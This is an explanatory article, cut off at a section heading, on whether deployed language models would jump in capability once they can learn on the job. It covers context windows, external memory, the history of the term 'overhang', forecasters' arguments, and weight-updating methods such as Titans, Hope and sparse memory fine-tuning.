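# Continual learning overhang: would AI systems jump in capability once deployed models can learn?

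## Frozen models, continual learning and the meaning of overhang

A continual learning overhang is a hypothetical build-up of unused ability in large language models, the artificial intelligence (AI) systems behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude. These models generate text and increasingly carry out long computer tasks as "agents". Companies train and release them, then mostly leave their internals unchanged until the next version. A released model therefore doesn't get better at a job by repeating it, unless someone writes down the lessons or trains them into a successor. Some forecasters think this limit holds back much of what AI systems could do, and that a working method for learning on the job would quickly release that ability. Others expect learning on the job to arrive piece by piece, or think a fair amount of it already exists.

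### One correction, from start to finish

A language model is a neural network, which consists of a very large collection of numbers, called weights, and fixed rules for combining them with an input to produce an output. During training, a developer runs the network on enormous amounts of text, and an algorithm repeatedly adjusts the weights to bring the outputs closer to the wanted ones. When training ends, the weights contain whatever the model can do without further instruction, from using French grammar to writing a sorting program. Anthropic's *How context affects Claude's performance and cost*, a lesson for users of its Claude models, calls this built-in knowledge "parametric memory".

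A model is deployed when its developer makes it available to users. Training ordinarily stops at that point and the weights stay fixed, so the model is called frozen. As a result, "deployed models do not learn from user interaction", according to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break*.

A frozen model can still take in text. Its context window is all the text it can draw on at one time, including the reply it is producing. Developers measure the window in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Anthropic's documentation page *Context windows* gives a limit of one million tokens for most current Claude models, or about three copies of *Moby-Dick*. According to the same page, accuracy and recall get worse as the window fills. On every turn of a conversation, the software passes the whole window through the model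 again.

In *Why I don’t think AGI is right around the corner*, Dwarkesh Patel (2025), who hosts a podcast about AI, gives an example of how these parts fit together. Patel would give a model an outline and ask it to draft an essay passage by passage. The first few passages were bad, so Patel would rewrite a paragraph from scratch, paste it into the conversation and tell the model that this was the standard. After that, the model's suggestions for the next paragraph were good.

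The correction and the rewritten paragraph were now in the context window, so the model had a sample of Patel's style to work from, though its weights were the same as before. Adapting to examples or feedback in the window without changing the weights is called in-context learning. It can be fast, and here one rewritten paragraph was enough.

The model's grasp of Patel's preferences is, as Patel puts it, "lost by the end of the session". The next session starts with the same weights and without the old conversation, so the drafts are bad again. A January 2026 essay, *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?*, compares this to anterograde amnesia, in which a patient keeps old memories but cannot form new ones.

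Two techniques reduce the loss. The first is compaction. When the context window is nearly full, the software has the model summarise the conversation, then replaces the conversation with the summary. This loses details. Patel found that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, would often undo an improvement that the two had worked out together, because the summary had left out the reason for it.

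External memory carries information from one session to another. The model writes notes to a file or database, and the software later puts them back into the context window. In Anthropic's illustration, a user states a preference on Tuesday, the model writes it down, and a new conversation on Thursday starts with the note included. Most chat products now have some form of external memory, according to the AI researcher Andrew Lampinen in *What are the real problems of continual learning?* (2026). A note such as "short sentences, no rhetorical questions" would have preserved part of Patel's correction, but it is much less clear that a note could have preserved all of it.

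### What counts as continual learning

The academic study of continual learning is older than chatbots. *Continual Learning and Catastrophic Forgetting* (van de Ven, Soures and Kudithipudi, 2024) defines it as learning incrementally "from a non-stationary stream of data", meaning data whose character shifts over time, as when a network first learns to recognise animals and then vehicles. This definition concerns the order in which data arrive and applies whether or not the system is deployed at the time.

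A more useful test for deployed agents comes from *Implications of continual learning for LLM agents*, a six-part series published in June 2026 on the online forum LessWrong ("LLM" stands for large language model). It counts an agent as a continual learner if the agent "undergoes persistent updates during deployment". This criterion is nearly yes-or-no, and it is not demanding. The series adds three criteria for an *effective* continual learner, each a matter of degree: the agent updates constantly, gains useful knowledge and skill efficiently from those updates, and does not lose existing abilities.

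The series names five places where an update can live. Patel's correction could in principle go into any of them:

- **The weights.** The developer trains the model further on the rewritten paragraph, and the numbers themselves change.
- **The context window.** The rewrite stays in the conversation and keeps working for as long as the conversation lasts.
- **External memory.** A style note goes into a file. Coding agents already keep lessons in files with names such as CLAUDE.md and SKILL.md, and the series counts these as early continual learning.
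- **The program around the model**, often called the scaffold. This is ordinary code that decides when to call the model and what text to give it. An update might add a step that compares each draft with three of Patel's published essays.
- **Tools.** These are the outside programs an agent can call on. The agent might write and save a script that flags phrases Patel always cuts.

In the broad sense, continual learning is any lasting improvement from experience during deployment, wherever it is stored. Some improvements last longer than others, and the authors count effective in-context learning over a very long context as a weaker form of continual learning than a change to the weights that persists indefinitely. The narrow sense covers only the first item on the list, weight updating.

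Much of the dispute over an overhang depends on which of these senses of learning people mean. Two forecasters can agree on every fact about current systems and still disagree about whether those systems learn. A forecaster who counts note files as learning will conclude that continual learning has begun and is gradually improving, while one who looks for changes in the weights will conclude that the main advance is still to come. Patel's own bar is a standard of performance, that an AI learn on the job as easily and quickly as a human would, so it doesn't exactly match either sense. A system could update its weights every night and still fall short of that standard, and a system with frozen weights and very good notes could conceivably reach it.

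There is still reason to think that it matters where a model stores what it learns. Patel imagines a saxophone teacher who gives each student one attempt, sends them away at the first mistake, and hands written instructions to the next student, who has never touched the instrument. In this example, nobody learns to play, however good the instructions become. *Implications of continual learning for LLM agents* sees a strong case that some parts of effective continual learning need weight updates, because current models cope badly with many interrelated ideas held only in the context window. It also says that major advances in AI may not require a breakthrough in continual learning. Lampinen leaves open whether a combination of notes, retrieval and occasional retraining will be enough, or whether the sharp boundary between context and weights must be removed.

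### Forgetting, and learning from few examples

A neural network stores its abilities in overlapping sets of weights, so training it on a new task can overwrite what an earlier task relied on. Researchers call this long-standing problem catastrophic forgetting, and van de Ven and colleagues write that neural networks tend to forget "quickly and drastically" when they learn something new. The standard defence is to mix old material in with the new, which becomes harder to do as the old material grows. Lampinen thinks the problem is smaller, though not gone, for large models. Developers already train them in several very different stages, which would not work if each stage erased the one before. Several studies have also found that "forgotten" knowledge often remains in the network, and that a little retraining of the final layers recovers it.

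Sample efficiency is how much a learner improves from each example or attempt. One learner may need ten tries to reach a skill that takes another ten thousand, and the difference matters on the job, where a manager gives a piece of advice once. Patel's human editors became very good by noticing small things, without anyone building a training course for each part of their work. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, told Patel in November 2025 that models "generalize dramatically worse than people". Current systems are most sample-efficient when learning in the context window, but they retain only what they learn in training, which usually needs far more examples.

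### Where the word "overhang" comes from

Forecasters first used "overhang" to describe computers. In *Hard takeoff*, written during a debate with the economist Robin Hanson, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2008) observed that processors ran at two billion cycles a second, while neurons fire perhaps a hundred times a second. Nobody knew how to use that speed for thinking. Yudkowsky argued that if somebody found out, the result could be "a huge, discontinuous jolt", because the computers already existed.

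Two years later, Anders Sandberg and Carl Shulman turned this idea into an argument about timing, summarised in Sandberg's *Why early singularities are softer* (2010). If hardware is the bottleneck, the first human-level AI appears as soon as the largest project can afford to run it, so there is little spare computing power for further copies and growth has to wait for more hardware. If software is the bottleneck, computers keep improving while researchers look for the missing insight, and by the time they find it there is far more hardware than one system needs. For example, if the price of computing halves every two years and the software arrives ten years after one copy became affordable, a budget that would have paid for one copy pays for 32. Sandberg and Shulman concluded that human-level AI would arrive more abruptly if it arrived late.

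AI Impacts' *Hardware overhang* (2018) defines the term as a situation in which enough hardware to run many powerful AI systems already exists by the time anyone develops the software. AI Impacts is a research group that studies the history and likely course of AI progress. Others use similar terms differently. LessWrong's wiki entry *Computing Overhang* applies that term to any new algorithm that exploits existing computers far more efficiently. Its example is a production-planning problem that computers solved 43 million times faster in 2003 than in 1988, with better hardware supplying a factor of about 1,000 and better algorithms about 43,000. Spread evenly over those fifteen years, the algorithmic gain amounts to a doubling in speed about once a year, which is not a sudden jump. A later LessWrong post, *Taboo "compute overhang"*, recommends that people define the term whenever they use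 it or else drop it.

In each sense, an overhang is a stock of unused potential that a single missing ingredient could release quickly. A large stock that can only be released slowly doesn't count. In the continual learning version, the missing ingredient is a way to retain and use experience, and the stock consists of capable models, their many copies already at work, and what those copies encounter every day. Patel stresses that AI systems, unlike people, could "amalgamate their learnings across all their copies". Pooling here means combining what many copies have learned into one model. The closest precedent in Yudkowsky's essay is a "still subtler kind of overhang", the human failure to make efficient use of experimental data already gathered. Unlike idle computers, such data can be used later only if someone has kept it.

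An objection from the older debate also applies to continual learning. Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) raised the prospect of a "content overhang", in which a new human-level AI learns a lot very quickly by reading the internet. In a reading group's discussion of the relevant chapter, *Superintelligence 6 intelligence explosion kinetics*, one participant asked why such a system would not have read most of the internet already, on its way to becoming human-level. Developers tend to use a technique or resource as soon as it helps a little. That doubt about the content overhang has held up well, since language models read much of the internet long before they could do most human jobs.

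### Sizing a jump

Words like "jump" need a unit. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* supplies one ("AGI" is artificial general intelligence, roughly AI with the full range of human mental abilities). A discontinuity is an advance that pushes some measure of progress well above its past trend, and its size is the number of years of past progress that the same improvement would have taken. For a measure that rises steadily:

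size in years = improvement from the single advance ÷ improvement per year before it

If test scores had been rising by 8 points a year and one release added 24, the discontinuity would be three years. For a measure that grows exponentially, the calculation uses doublings, so a tenfold jump in something that used to double every year is worth about 3.3 years. AI Impacts' own example is computer chess, where the best program's rating in 2007 was a little over five years ahead of trend.

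The method depends on judgement about how to extend the old trend, and it breaks down for anything that starts at zero. AI Impacts gives the example of a scooter brand whose numbers went from zero to one on the first day of production, which the method counts as an infinite number of years' progress. Continual learning has the same problem under its natural measure, the learning gain, which is a system's score with past experience minus its score without it. A frozen model with no notes has a learning gain of zero by definition, so the first system to show any gain, however small, would count as an infinite leap. A broader measure that was already rising, such as the range of jobs an AI can do to a professional standard, avoids this problem.

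A jump also differs from a change of pace. If AI jumps ahead by three years' worth of progress and then improves at the old rate, it stays three years ahead of the old trend. If progress doubles in speed without a jump, AI is also three years ahead after three years, but the lead keeps growing.

Patel predicts "a huge discontinuity in the value of the models", but economic value can change without a matching change in test scores. In 2025 Patel still paid a person to clean up transcripts that a model could technically rewrite, because the person learned what Patel wanted and the model did not. If a modest improvement in learning had been enough to change that decision, the model would have taken over the whole job while its scores on standard tests barely moved.

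## The argument for a sudden jump and the conditions it needs

No single author has set out the whole argument for a continual learning overhang. Patel supplied the economic part in June 2025, Sutskever described a suitable kind of learner that November, and an essay from early 2026 added that most of the necessary parts already exist. The three accounts agree that learning on the job would change a great deal, but they differ on what would have to be built first.

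### Where the argument comes from

Patel (2025) disagreed with two Anthropic researchers, Sholto Douglas and Trenton Bricken. Bricken had said on Patel's podcast that white-collar jobs would be automated within five years even if AI progress stalled, because the work is so valuable and the training data are easy enough to collect. Patel thought that if progress stalled completely, less than a quarter of white-collar employment would disappear. Patel had spent perhaps a hundred hours building small tools to tidy transcripts, find clips and draft essays. These short tasks take text in and produce text, so they should suit a language model, but Patel rated the results five out of ten. A human editor might also start at five but would be much better after six months, while the model would still be at five.

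Patel uses the saxophone lesson to argue that better instructions won't close this gap, and on his view most jobs involve some skills that, like playing the saxophone, have to be learned through practice. A follow-up by Patel (2025), *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, recounts a dinner conversation between a biologist and an AI researcher. The biologist had been looking at slides and deciding whether each dot was a macrophage, a type of immune cell, or only looked like one. The researcher answered that image classification is a textbook problem and that one could easily train a model to do it. Patel argues that it isn't worth building one training pipeline for the way a single laboratory prepares its slides, and then another for the next small task, when a person picks up both in the course of their work.

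Patel predicts a "huge discontinuity" once AI systems can learn on the job as people do. Copies of one model would work throughout the economy, each learning its own job, and would merge what they had learned, so one model would in effect be learning every job at once. Patel thinks that even without further progress in algorithms, this model might "functionally become a superintelligence quite rapidly", meaning an AI far more capable than people. Patel did not expect this soon, and put even odds on human-like learning in any white-collar job by 2032.

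Sutskever reaches a similar conclusion by criticizing the term AGI. In *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*, Sutskever told Patel that the term led people to imagine a finished mind that can do every job on the day of its release. By that standard "a human being is not an AGI", because people have a foundation of skills but lack a huge amount of knowledge and learn as they go. Sutskever would aim for something like a "superintelligent 15-year-old that's very eager to go", which its makers would send out to become a programmer or a doctor and which would gain most of its competence through trial and error at work. When Patel suggested that such learners could merge what they knew, Sutskever thought very rapid economic growth was possible but would not guess how rapid, because "the world is just really big" and its parts move at different speeds.

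This is not quite an overhang, because today's models already know a great deal but learn badly. The fifteen-year-old would be a new kind of learner that starts out knowing "not very much" and might look unimpressive at first.

*Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* starts instead from current models, which it says have two superhuman memories. The first is the weights, which hold more facts and skills than a person could acquire in several lifetimes. By the start of 2026, the best models had passed 90% on a test of graduate-level science where specialists with doctorates score around 70%. The second is the context window. Even a window of 128,000 tokens, small by current standards, can hold a 300-page book. But nothing in the context window gets stored in the weights. The essay takes two experimental designs from Google, Titans and Hope, as signs that the two memories can be connected.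 It concludes that the path to AGI "may be shorter than expected" if such methods scale and no other major obstacle appears.

### The argument in steps

Combining the three gives an argument with five premises:

1. Current models know enough, and adapt well enough within a session, to do far more of the world's work than they do now.
2. They fall short mainly because they don't keep what they learn on the job. Most jobs depend on knowledge and habits peculiar to one workplace, which no developer can train in beforehand.
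3. Somebody will find a method that lets a model keep what it learns, and developers will be able to fit it to models they already have.
4. Many copies of these models are already at work, and they can pool what they learn, so that one copy's lesson improves all of them.
5. Learning and pooling would take weeks or months, while the same improvement would otherwise take years.

Therefore, soon after the method arrives, AI systems will make years' worth of progress at the earlier rate.

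The first and third premises come mainly from the overhang essay, and the second and fourth from Patel. The fifth is mostly unstated, but the conclusion doesn't follow without it.

The fourth premise also assumes that one way of learning would work for very different jobs. Forethought, a research organisation, supports this with two examples. Researchers developed the transformer, the network design behind most language models, for text, but it also works for images, sound and the control of agents. Human learning evolved for life on the savanna, yet people can learn string theory. These examples make it more likely that a good method would be general, but they don't show how quickly a system using it would learn a given job.

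### Three kinds of jump

"Progress" in the conclusion could mean three things. A jump in capability is a sudden rise in the range or difficulty of the tasks that AI systems can do. A jump in economic value is a sudden rise in what their work is worth to the people who would pay for it. A jump in the rate of progress means that systems begin to improve faster each year and keep doing so, even if they are no better at first.

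Patel's claim is mainly about value, which could jump without much change in capability. A model that learned to sort one laboratory's cells would add little value by itself. But Patel thinks a worker does a hundred things a day that need judgement and skills learned on the job, so models that learned many such tasks could add a great deal of value in total.

The overhang essay makes the stronger claim that continual learning could bring a "step change in general capability". Capability could also rise without adding much value right away, for instance if a developer kept a fast-learning system for its own research or companies refused to let a shared model learn from their private records.

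The same essay predicts that models will "compound their own improvements", which is a claim about how fast they improve. A model that learns at work becomes more useful, so more people use it, and it gathers more experience. This loop could start with gains too small to notice and still matter more in the end than a large one-time improvement. It could also slow down if models learn most of what there is to know about a job in the first few months.

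### Ten months of progress, in a week or in ten months

A hypothetical example illustrates the difference between a jump and a faster trend. METR, an organisation that tests AI agents, measures how long a person would need for the tasks that a model can complete half the time. According to *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?*, this task length doubled about every seven months over six years, and every four to five months from 2024. If it ordinarily doubles every five months, a learning method that raises it from eight hours to 32 adds two doublings, which is equivalent to ten months of progress.

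The table compares two ways in which this gain could arrive. In both, ordinary progress continues alongside it.

| Time since the method appeared | No method | Whole gain in the first week | Gain spread over ten months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 week | about 8 hours | about 32 hours | about 8 hours |
| 5 months | 16 hours | 64 hours | 32 hours |
| 10 months | 32 hours | 128 hours | 128 hours |
| 15 months | 64 hours | 256 hours | 256 hours |

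If the gain arrives in a week, it is a jump of ten months' progress. If it is spread over ten months, it only doubles the rate of progress for that time, with the length doubling every two and a half months. The two paths meet at month ten and are the same afterwards. The main difference is how long everyone else has to react. On the slower path, an employer or regulator who checks at month five finds a model ahead of schedule but not astonishing.

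The last row assumes that the method stops helping after ten months. If it kept progress at the doubled rate instead, the model would reach 512 hours by month fifteen, twice the figure for the sudden jump, and the lead would keep growing. A lasting increase in the rate of progress can therefore overtake a sudden jump fairly soon.

Any single advance also looks like a smaller jump when progress is already fast. When task length doubled every seven months, a fourfold gain equaled fourteen months of progress. At the five-month rate, a jump equal to three years of progress would require a gain of almost 150 times, from eight hours to nearly 1,200, which is more than half a working year.

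The overhang essay suggests that continual learning could be a turning point like reinforcement learning, in which a developer has a model attempt tasks and trains it on a score for the results. The essay notes that many people credit reinforcement learning with the recent acceleration in METR's measure. But that acceleration, from a doubling every seven months to one every four or five, increased the pace by roughly half, so this precedent fits a faster trend better than a sudden jump.

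### Five conditions

For a sudden jump in capability, five things need to be true.

1. Lack of learning is what limits models now. If agents mostly fail for other reasons, an agent with an excellent memory will mostly go on failing.
2. Developers can add a learning method cheaply to models that already exist. A method that needs a new kind of model, trained from the beginning, leaves the existing stock where it is. Sutskever's fifteen-year-old might be a case of this.
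3. The gains come fast. They might not if, as the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt warned in reply to Patel, learning from few examples takes a great deal of computing.
4. Substitutes have not already captured the gains. *Prosaic Continual Learning*, a post from early 2026, expects improvements in notes and long contexts to become "quite useful over 2026 and 2027", and whatever these supply is no longer waiting for release.
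5. The method does not arrive in weak early versions. Patel, for one, expects that it will.

The other two kinds of jump have weaker requirements. Value could jump even if the inability to learn holds AI back in only some jobs, as long as there are many such jobs and the method is cheap to use. A lasting rise in the rate of progress does not require the third or fifth condition, since a weak early version would be enough if it kept improving.

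The first two conditions also make the fourth and fifth less likely to hold. If learning is the main thing missing and is cheap to add, every developer has a strong reason to ship the first version that half works, and every customer has a reason to make do with notes in the meantime. A sudden jump therefore seems to need a method that gives almost no benefit until it is nearly complete. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, thinks continual learning could be like this. In a remark quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning*, he calls it the sort of limitation that is "true until one day someone discovers a magic trick".

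### Whether learning is what limits models now

It is fairly clear that models learn poorly on the job. *AGI's Last Bottlenecks*, an article from October 2025, divided general intelligence into broad areas and found that long-term memory storage was the only one in which GPT-4 and GPT-5 both scored zero. The first condition depends on how much better the models would do their work if they had this ability, which the scores don't measure.

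Better evidence comes from comparing AI agents' experience with their skill. *Implications of continual learning for LLM agents* points out that AI agents collectively gather experience of AI research much faster than any one person does. Yet as of June 2026, they were still worse at carrying out a whole research project than capable people with years of practice. This suggests that the agents are failing to turn much of their experience into skill. The series extends this argument to most open-ended jobs that people can do remotely.

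Patel also sees evidence in what AI companies buy. They pay for many specially built practice tasks that teach models to use a web browser or build financial models in Excel. A person learns a new program by using it, so if the companies expected their models to do the same soon, much of this spending would be pointless. An obvious objection is that teaching Excel once, centrally, is more efficient than having every copy learn it separately. Patel accepts this for common tools but thinks people underrate how much of a job is specific to one company.

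Mowshowitz doubts that the comparison with human workers is fair. Many employees take years to bring in more than they cost, and an American doctor needs a college degree, four years of medical school and a residency before working independently. Hardly anyone has put comparable effort into preparing a model for one job. Mowshowitz thinks that Patel's essay-writing problem would largely go away if each session began with a well-chosen set of past corrections. Mowshowitz even disputes the saxophone example, arguing that a series of forgetful pupils could produce a program that makes a robot play the instrument if they had enough attempts, a very large store of notes and the freedom to write software. That seems right, but it takes a lot of expert effort for each task, and Patel's complaint was that people don't need this.

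#### Greenblatt: agents fail for other reasons

Greenblatt agreed with much of what Patel wrote but thought that, for most useful tasks, something other than learning on the job was holding AI back. In mid-2025, agents working alone on software could not match human engineers who had three hours for the task. Greenblatt attributed this to the agents being "bad agents" or "generally dumb/confused". People learn little about a particular job in three hours, so when an agent falls behind in that time, the cause is mostly something else.

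Greenblatt also argued that existing methods could probably have handled Patel's podcast tasks, using an automated loop of fine-tuning (extra training on a narrow set of examples) with some reinforcement learning. Since nobody had turned this into an easy-to-use product, he inferred that developers presumably had easier improvements to make elsewhere.

One reply is that the engineer's three hours depend on years of practice. People learn at work to check their results and to recognise a dead end, so an agent may be bad at these things because it has never learned from its own attempts. But this reply has become somewhat less convincing since 2025. By late 2026 agents could often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and most of the models they used had fixed weights. Developers had evidently trained a good deal of competence into these models before release.

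A better reply is that the limits on models change over time. As agents get less confused, people give them longer projects, and on a project of several months, what a worker learned in the first month matters in the second. Greenblatt's three-hour test would not measure that. Greenblatt also limited the objection to gradual improvements in learning. Greenblatt thought a system that learned from each example as efficiently as a person does would "immediately yield strong results". Greenblatt and Patel therefore disagree mostly about what a modest improvement would achieve.

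#### Nesov: the missing part is general reinforcement learning

Vladimir Nesov, who writes about AI forecasting, thinks that memory and skill are separate problems. Training on large amounts of text gives a model broad but shallow abilities. Reinforcement learning gives it deep ability, enough for a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad, but mostly in skills for which developers have prepared practice tasks with answers a computer can check. Nesov expects the first products sold as continual learning to resemble a very long context window that doesn't get worse as it fills. These would help an agent keep track of its job but wouldn't give it the skill that comes from many scored attempts. Building that skill would require reinforcement learning to run automatically on whatever unusual tasks each agent meets. Without such automation, Nesov doesn't expect continual learning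 to bring AGI forward into the years from 2026 to 2028, although it could lead many more people to use AI.

Part of the reply is that better retention should also improve capability. Agents on long projects lose information each time the software summarises the context window, and the errors build up. An agent that kept track of its work over several weeks could finish tasks that it now abandons, even if none of its individual skills had improved.

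The main part of the reply is that learning on the job, as Patel means it, already includes what Nesov says is missing. Greenblatt guesses that people learn at work mainly by noticing that something went well or badly and adjusting, which is close to reinforcement learning. Current models are worse at this because they learn less from each attempt and can't judge their own work reliably enough to train on those judgements, since training tends to exploit any flaw in them. Greenblatt regards both weaknesses as differences of degree and says they are getting smaller. Patel has considered whether a model might turn a manager's comments into practice problems for itself, but thought this sounded "really hard" and might not carry over to different kinds of work.

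#### What "learning" has to include

Sutskever otherwise agrees with Patel, but gives an example that weakens the first condition. A programmer asks a model to fix a bug, and the model fixes it but introduces a second one. When the programmer points out the second bug, the model apologises and brings back the first, and it can keep alternating between the two. The whole exchange is in the context window, so lost memory can't be the explanation. Sutskever suspects that models generalise poorly, meaning that they fail to apply a lesson to cases slightly different from the one they learned it from. A model with this fault and a permanent memory would remember many lessons but misapply a good part of them.

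Expert opinion doesn't settle the matter. *Perspectives on Continual Learning* quotes the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, who in October 2025 listed continual learning among the things agents lacked, along with enough intelligence and the ability to use a computer. The post also reports a small survey of AI safety researchers, in which four of the six who answered one question gave better than even odds that the first AI systems able to do most of the world's jobs would be continual learners. Even if they are right, continual learning might not be what made those systems capable.

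The first condition, that lack of learning is the main limit, looks strongest for jobs like Patel's, where the model is already competent and lacks only knowledge of one employer's taste or one laboratory's slides. This favours a jump in value. For capability in general, it depends on what "learning" means. If it means only keeping information, a cheap addition to existing models is easy to imagine, but Greenblatt, Nesov and Sutskever all give reasons to think it would leave the main faults in place. If it means learning as a good employee does, then lack of it probably is the main limit, but that kind of learning requires several abilities. Bing Liu, a computer scientist who wrote a textbook on continual learning, told Transformer, in *Teaching AI to learn*, that a system would have to gather its own training data from new experiences, work out what problem it is trying to solve, and absorb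 the result without overwriting what it knew. The more of these abilities "learning" includes, the harder it is to believe the second condition, that a single method could cheaply add it to existing models.

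## How a model's weights can be updated after deployment

A developer can already change the weights of any model it owns by fine-tuning, which works on models of every size. But a model fine-tuned on its own recent experience tends to get worse at other things, and it often learns less than the developer wanted. Since the start of 2025, researchers have proposed several ways to avoid these problems. There can be an overhang only if at least one of them works on large models that already exist.

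### What goes wrong with plain fine-tuning

A developer could train a model overnight on Patel's rewritten paragraph. The training software would adjust the weights to make each word more probable given the words before it, and after enough repetitions the model could reproduce the paragraph word for word.

A model trained on a long series of new facts will probably forget a good deal of what it knew. In *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning*, Lin, Zettlemoyer and colleagues (2025) taught 1,000 trivia facts, one after another, to a model with 1.3 billion weights, then tested it on NaturalQuestions, a separate question-answering test. Its score dropped by 89% after full fine-tuning, which can change every weight, and by 71% after LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains a small set of extra ones alongside them. The model was weak at this test, scoring only about 0.14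 out of 1 even in the gentlest training runs, and a stronger model might retain more.

A single paragraph is also very little data. *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026) describes a test of this with Qwen3, a family of open models from the Chinese company Alibaba. The researchers trained invented facts into the weights, then measured the gap between how well a model could recite a fact and how well it could use the fact to answer new questions. The gap was 27.4 points after training on the bare statement and 5.4 points after training on varied restatements. Another model can easily restate a fact, but it is harder to see what a restatement of Patel's taste would be. The developer would need many new passages in the right style, and a model that could write those would have little need for the training.

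The developer also has to know which parts of the experience were right. Patel's session contains several bad drafts and one good rewrite, and training on the whole transcript would also make the model more likely to produce drafts like the bad ones. A person could mark the good part here, but most work doesn't come with a corrected version, and an editor who accepts a draft may have liked it or been in a hurry.

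### Titans: a memory network that keeps training

One way to protect the main model is to leave its weights alone and update a smaller component instead. *Titans* (Behrouz, Zhong and Mirrokni, 2025) added a second network to a language model to store what the model has read. This memory network's weights keep changing while the model is in use.

For each token, the model computes two lists of numbers, a key and a value, which work roughly like the label on a folder and the papers inside. The memory network should return the value when it receives the key. Its error is the squared distance between what it returns and the correct value:

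ℓ = ‖M(k) − v‖²

Here M is the memory network, k the key and v the value. The gradient of this error, written ∇ℓ, shows how the error would change if each weight in the memory changed slightly. The researchers call it "surprise", because it is large when a token doesn't fit what the memory already holds. The update has two parts:

Sₜ = ηₜ Sₜ₋₁ − θₜ ∇ℓ(Mₜ₋₁; xₜ)

Mₜ = (1 − αₜ) Mₜ₋₁ + Sₜ

- **xₜ** is the token at position t in the text.
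- **Mₜ** stands for the memory's weights after that token, and **Mₜ₋₁** for its weights just before.
- **Sₜ** is the change that the token causes.
- **θₜ** (theta) sets how strongly the new surprise counts.
- **ηₜ** (eta) sets how much of the previous change, Sₜ₋₁, carries over. Without it, the memory could record a surprising moment and miss the details that come right after.
- **αₜ** (alpha) is the share of the old memory to erase, from 0 for none to 1 for all of it.

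The model computes theta, eta and alpha afresh for each token, and it learns how to set them during its original training.

Suppose the memory has a single weight that starts at 0, the key is 1 and the correct value is 10. The gradient is −20, so with theta at 0.1 the weight rises by 2. If the same token comes up again, the gradient is −16. With eta at 0.5 and alpha at 0.1, the change is 0.5 × 2 + 1.6 = 2.6, and the new weight is 0.9 × 2 + 2.6 = 4.4. After two readings, the weight is a little under halfway to the correct value. To look something up later, the model passes a query through the memory without changing the memory.

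The first Titans models were small, with 170 million to 760 million weights, and the researchers trained them all from scratch. The models could handle texts of more than two million tokens and did better than ordinary Transformers with the same context window. According to *Titans Revisited* (2025), the results were hard to reproduce because the original paper came without code and left several design choices unclear.

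The bigger limitation for an overhang is that the memory doesn't last. *ATLAS* (2025), a follow-up to Titans, acknowledges that typically no lasting learning or skill carries over to a new context "once the memory is cleared". So Titans changes its weights after deployment but isn't much of a continual learner. In practice it works like a very long context window, which is what Nesov expected from the first products sold as continual learning.

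### Hope: fast and slow weights

Google researchers tried to make some of the learning last longer in a later design called Hope, described in *Nested Learning* (Behrouz, Razaviyayn and colleagues, 2025). An ordinary Transformer is a stack of blocks, each with an attention layer, which draws on other tokens in the context window, and a feed-forward layer, which holds much of the knowledge from training. During use, the attention layer responds to every new token, while the feed-forward weights never change. Hope adds components that update at rates between these two.

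It replaces the single feed-forward layer with a chain of them, each with its own schedule. A layer waits for a fixed number of tokens, C, and then makes one combined update:

new weights = old weights − sum of (step size × gradient) over the last C tokens

An ordinary Transformer is the special case with one layer that never updates. Suppose one layer in Hope updates every 500 tokens and another every 50,000. A correction from Patel would reach the fast layer almost at once, but a long conversation about something else might then overwrite it. The slow layer could still hold some of what the fast layer lost. The full version of Hope also includes a form of Titans that generates its own training targets.

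Unlike the original Titans work, *Nested Learning* converts existing models. The researchers took two of Meta's Llama 3 models, the larger with 8 billion weights, and used their feed-forward layers as the starting point for the new ones. With the step size set to zero, a converted model would behave as it did before. They then trained the converted models on 15 billion more tokens, about a thousandth of the more than 15 trillion Meta had used to train Llama 3.

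The converted models learned to sort text into categories that arrived in stages, such as 77 kinds of question from bank customers. They did better than unconverted Llama models that had received the same 15 billion tokens of extra training and were given examples in the context window. They also did better than two established continual learning methods. In another test, models learned to translate Manchu and Kalamang, one after the other. The ordinary model did much worse than when it learned each language separately, while a version of Hope with three extra speeds nearly matched those separate results.

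This is the best evidence so far that a developer could add weight updating to an existing model at low cost. But the conversion changed only the feed-forward layers and kept Llama's attention, so it didn't test the full Hope design. The researchers trained the full design from scratch, with up to 1.3 billion weights. It averaged 58.0% on a set of language and common-sense tests, against 56.8% for Titans and 53.4% for a standard Transformer, but it was much worse at finding exact details in long texts. Sorting bank queries is also much simpler than learning a job. In the experiments, the researchers presented the material in one planned sequence, and they never tracked a model through weeks of ordinary use.

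### Sparse memory fine-tuning: changing only a few weights

To make updates that last, Lin and colleagues looked for a way to fine-tune a model while changing as little of it as possible. They replaced one feed-forward layer in the middle of their model with a pool of a million memory slots. Each slot holds 1,024 trainable numbers, and each token uses only a tiny share of the slots.

Training every slot that a new fact uses still causes forgetting, because some of those slots also help with grammar or other general knowledge. The method therefore ranks the slots by how heavily the new material uses them compared with ordinary text, with the same formula that search engines use to find a document's distinctive words. It trains only the top 500 slots and freezes everything else. A single fact seems to involve between 100 and 500 slots.

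Sparse fine-tuning lowered the model's score on NaturalQuestions by 11%, compared with 89% for full fine-tuning and 71% for LoRA, and the model learned the new trivia at least as well. Some of the advantage came from a different training algorithm, but sparse fine-tuning still caused less forgetting when all three methods used the same one. It also caused less forgetting when the model learned from a stream of 1,824 Wikipedia passages.

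Most existing models have no such memory slots. In *Improving Sparse Memory Finetuning*, Goyal, Kanchi and colleagues (2026) tried to add them to a Qwen model with half a billion weights. They replaced three of its feed-forward layers with untrained memory layers, which damaged the model, and then repaired it by training it on thousands of ordinary conversations. After that, the model learned new trivia with less forgetting than full fine-tuning caused. The comparison somewhat favors the new method, since full fine-tuning had made only limited progress on the trivia in the same number of steps. Removing layers is also riskier than reusing them as Hope does, and the repair might take more training in a more capable model.

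Both experiments dealt with facts, which a model can simply look up in external memory. Lin and colleagues acknowledge this and hope the method will eventually let coding agents learn from their mistakes. They left that goal, and work on larger models, for future research.

### Test-time training: preparing a model to be updated

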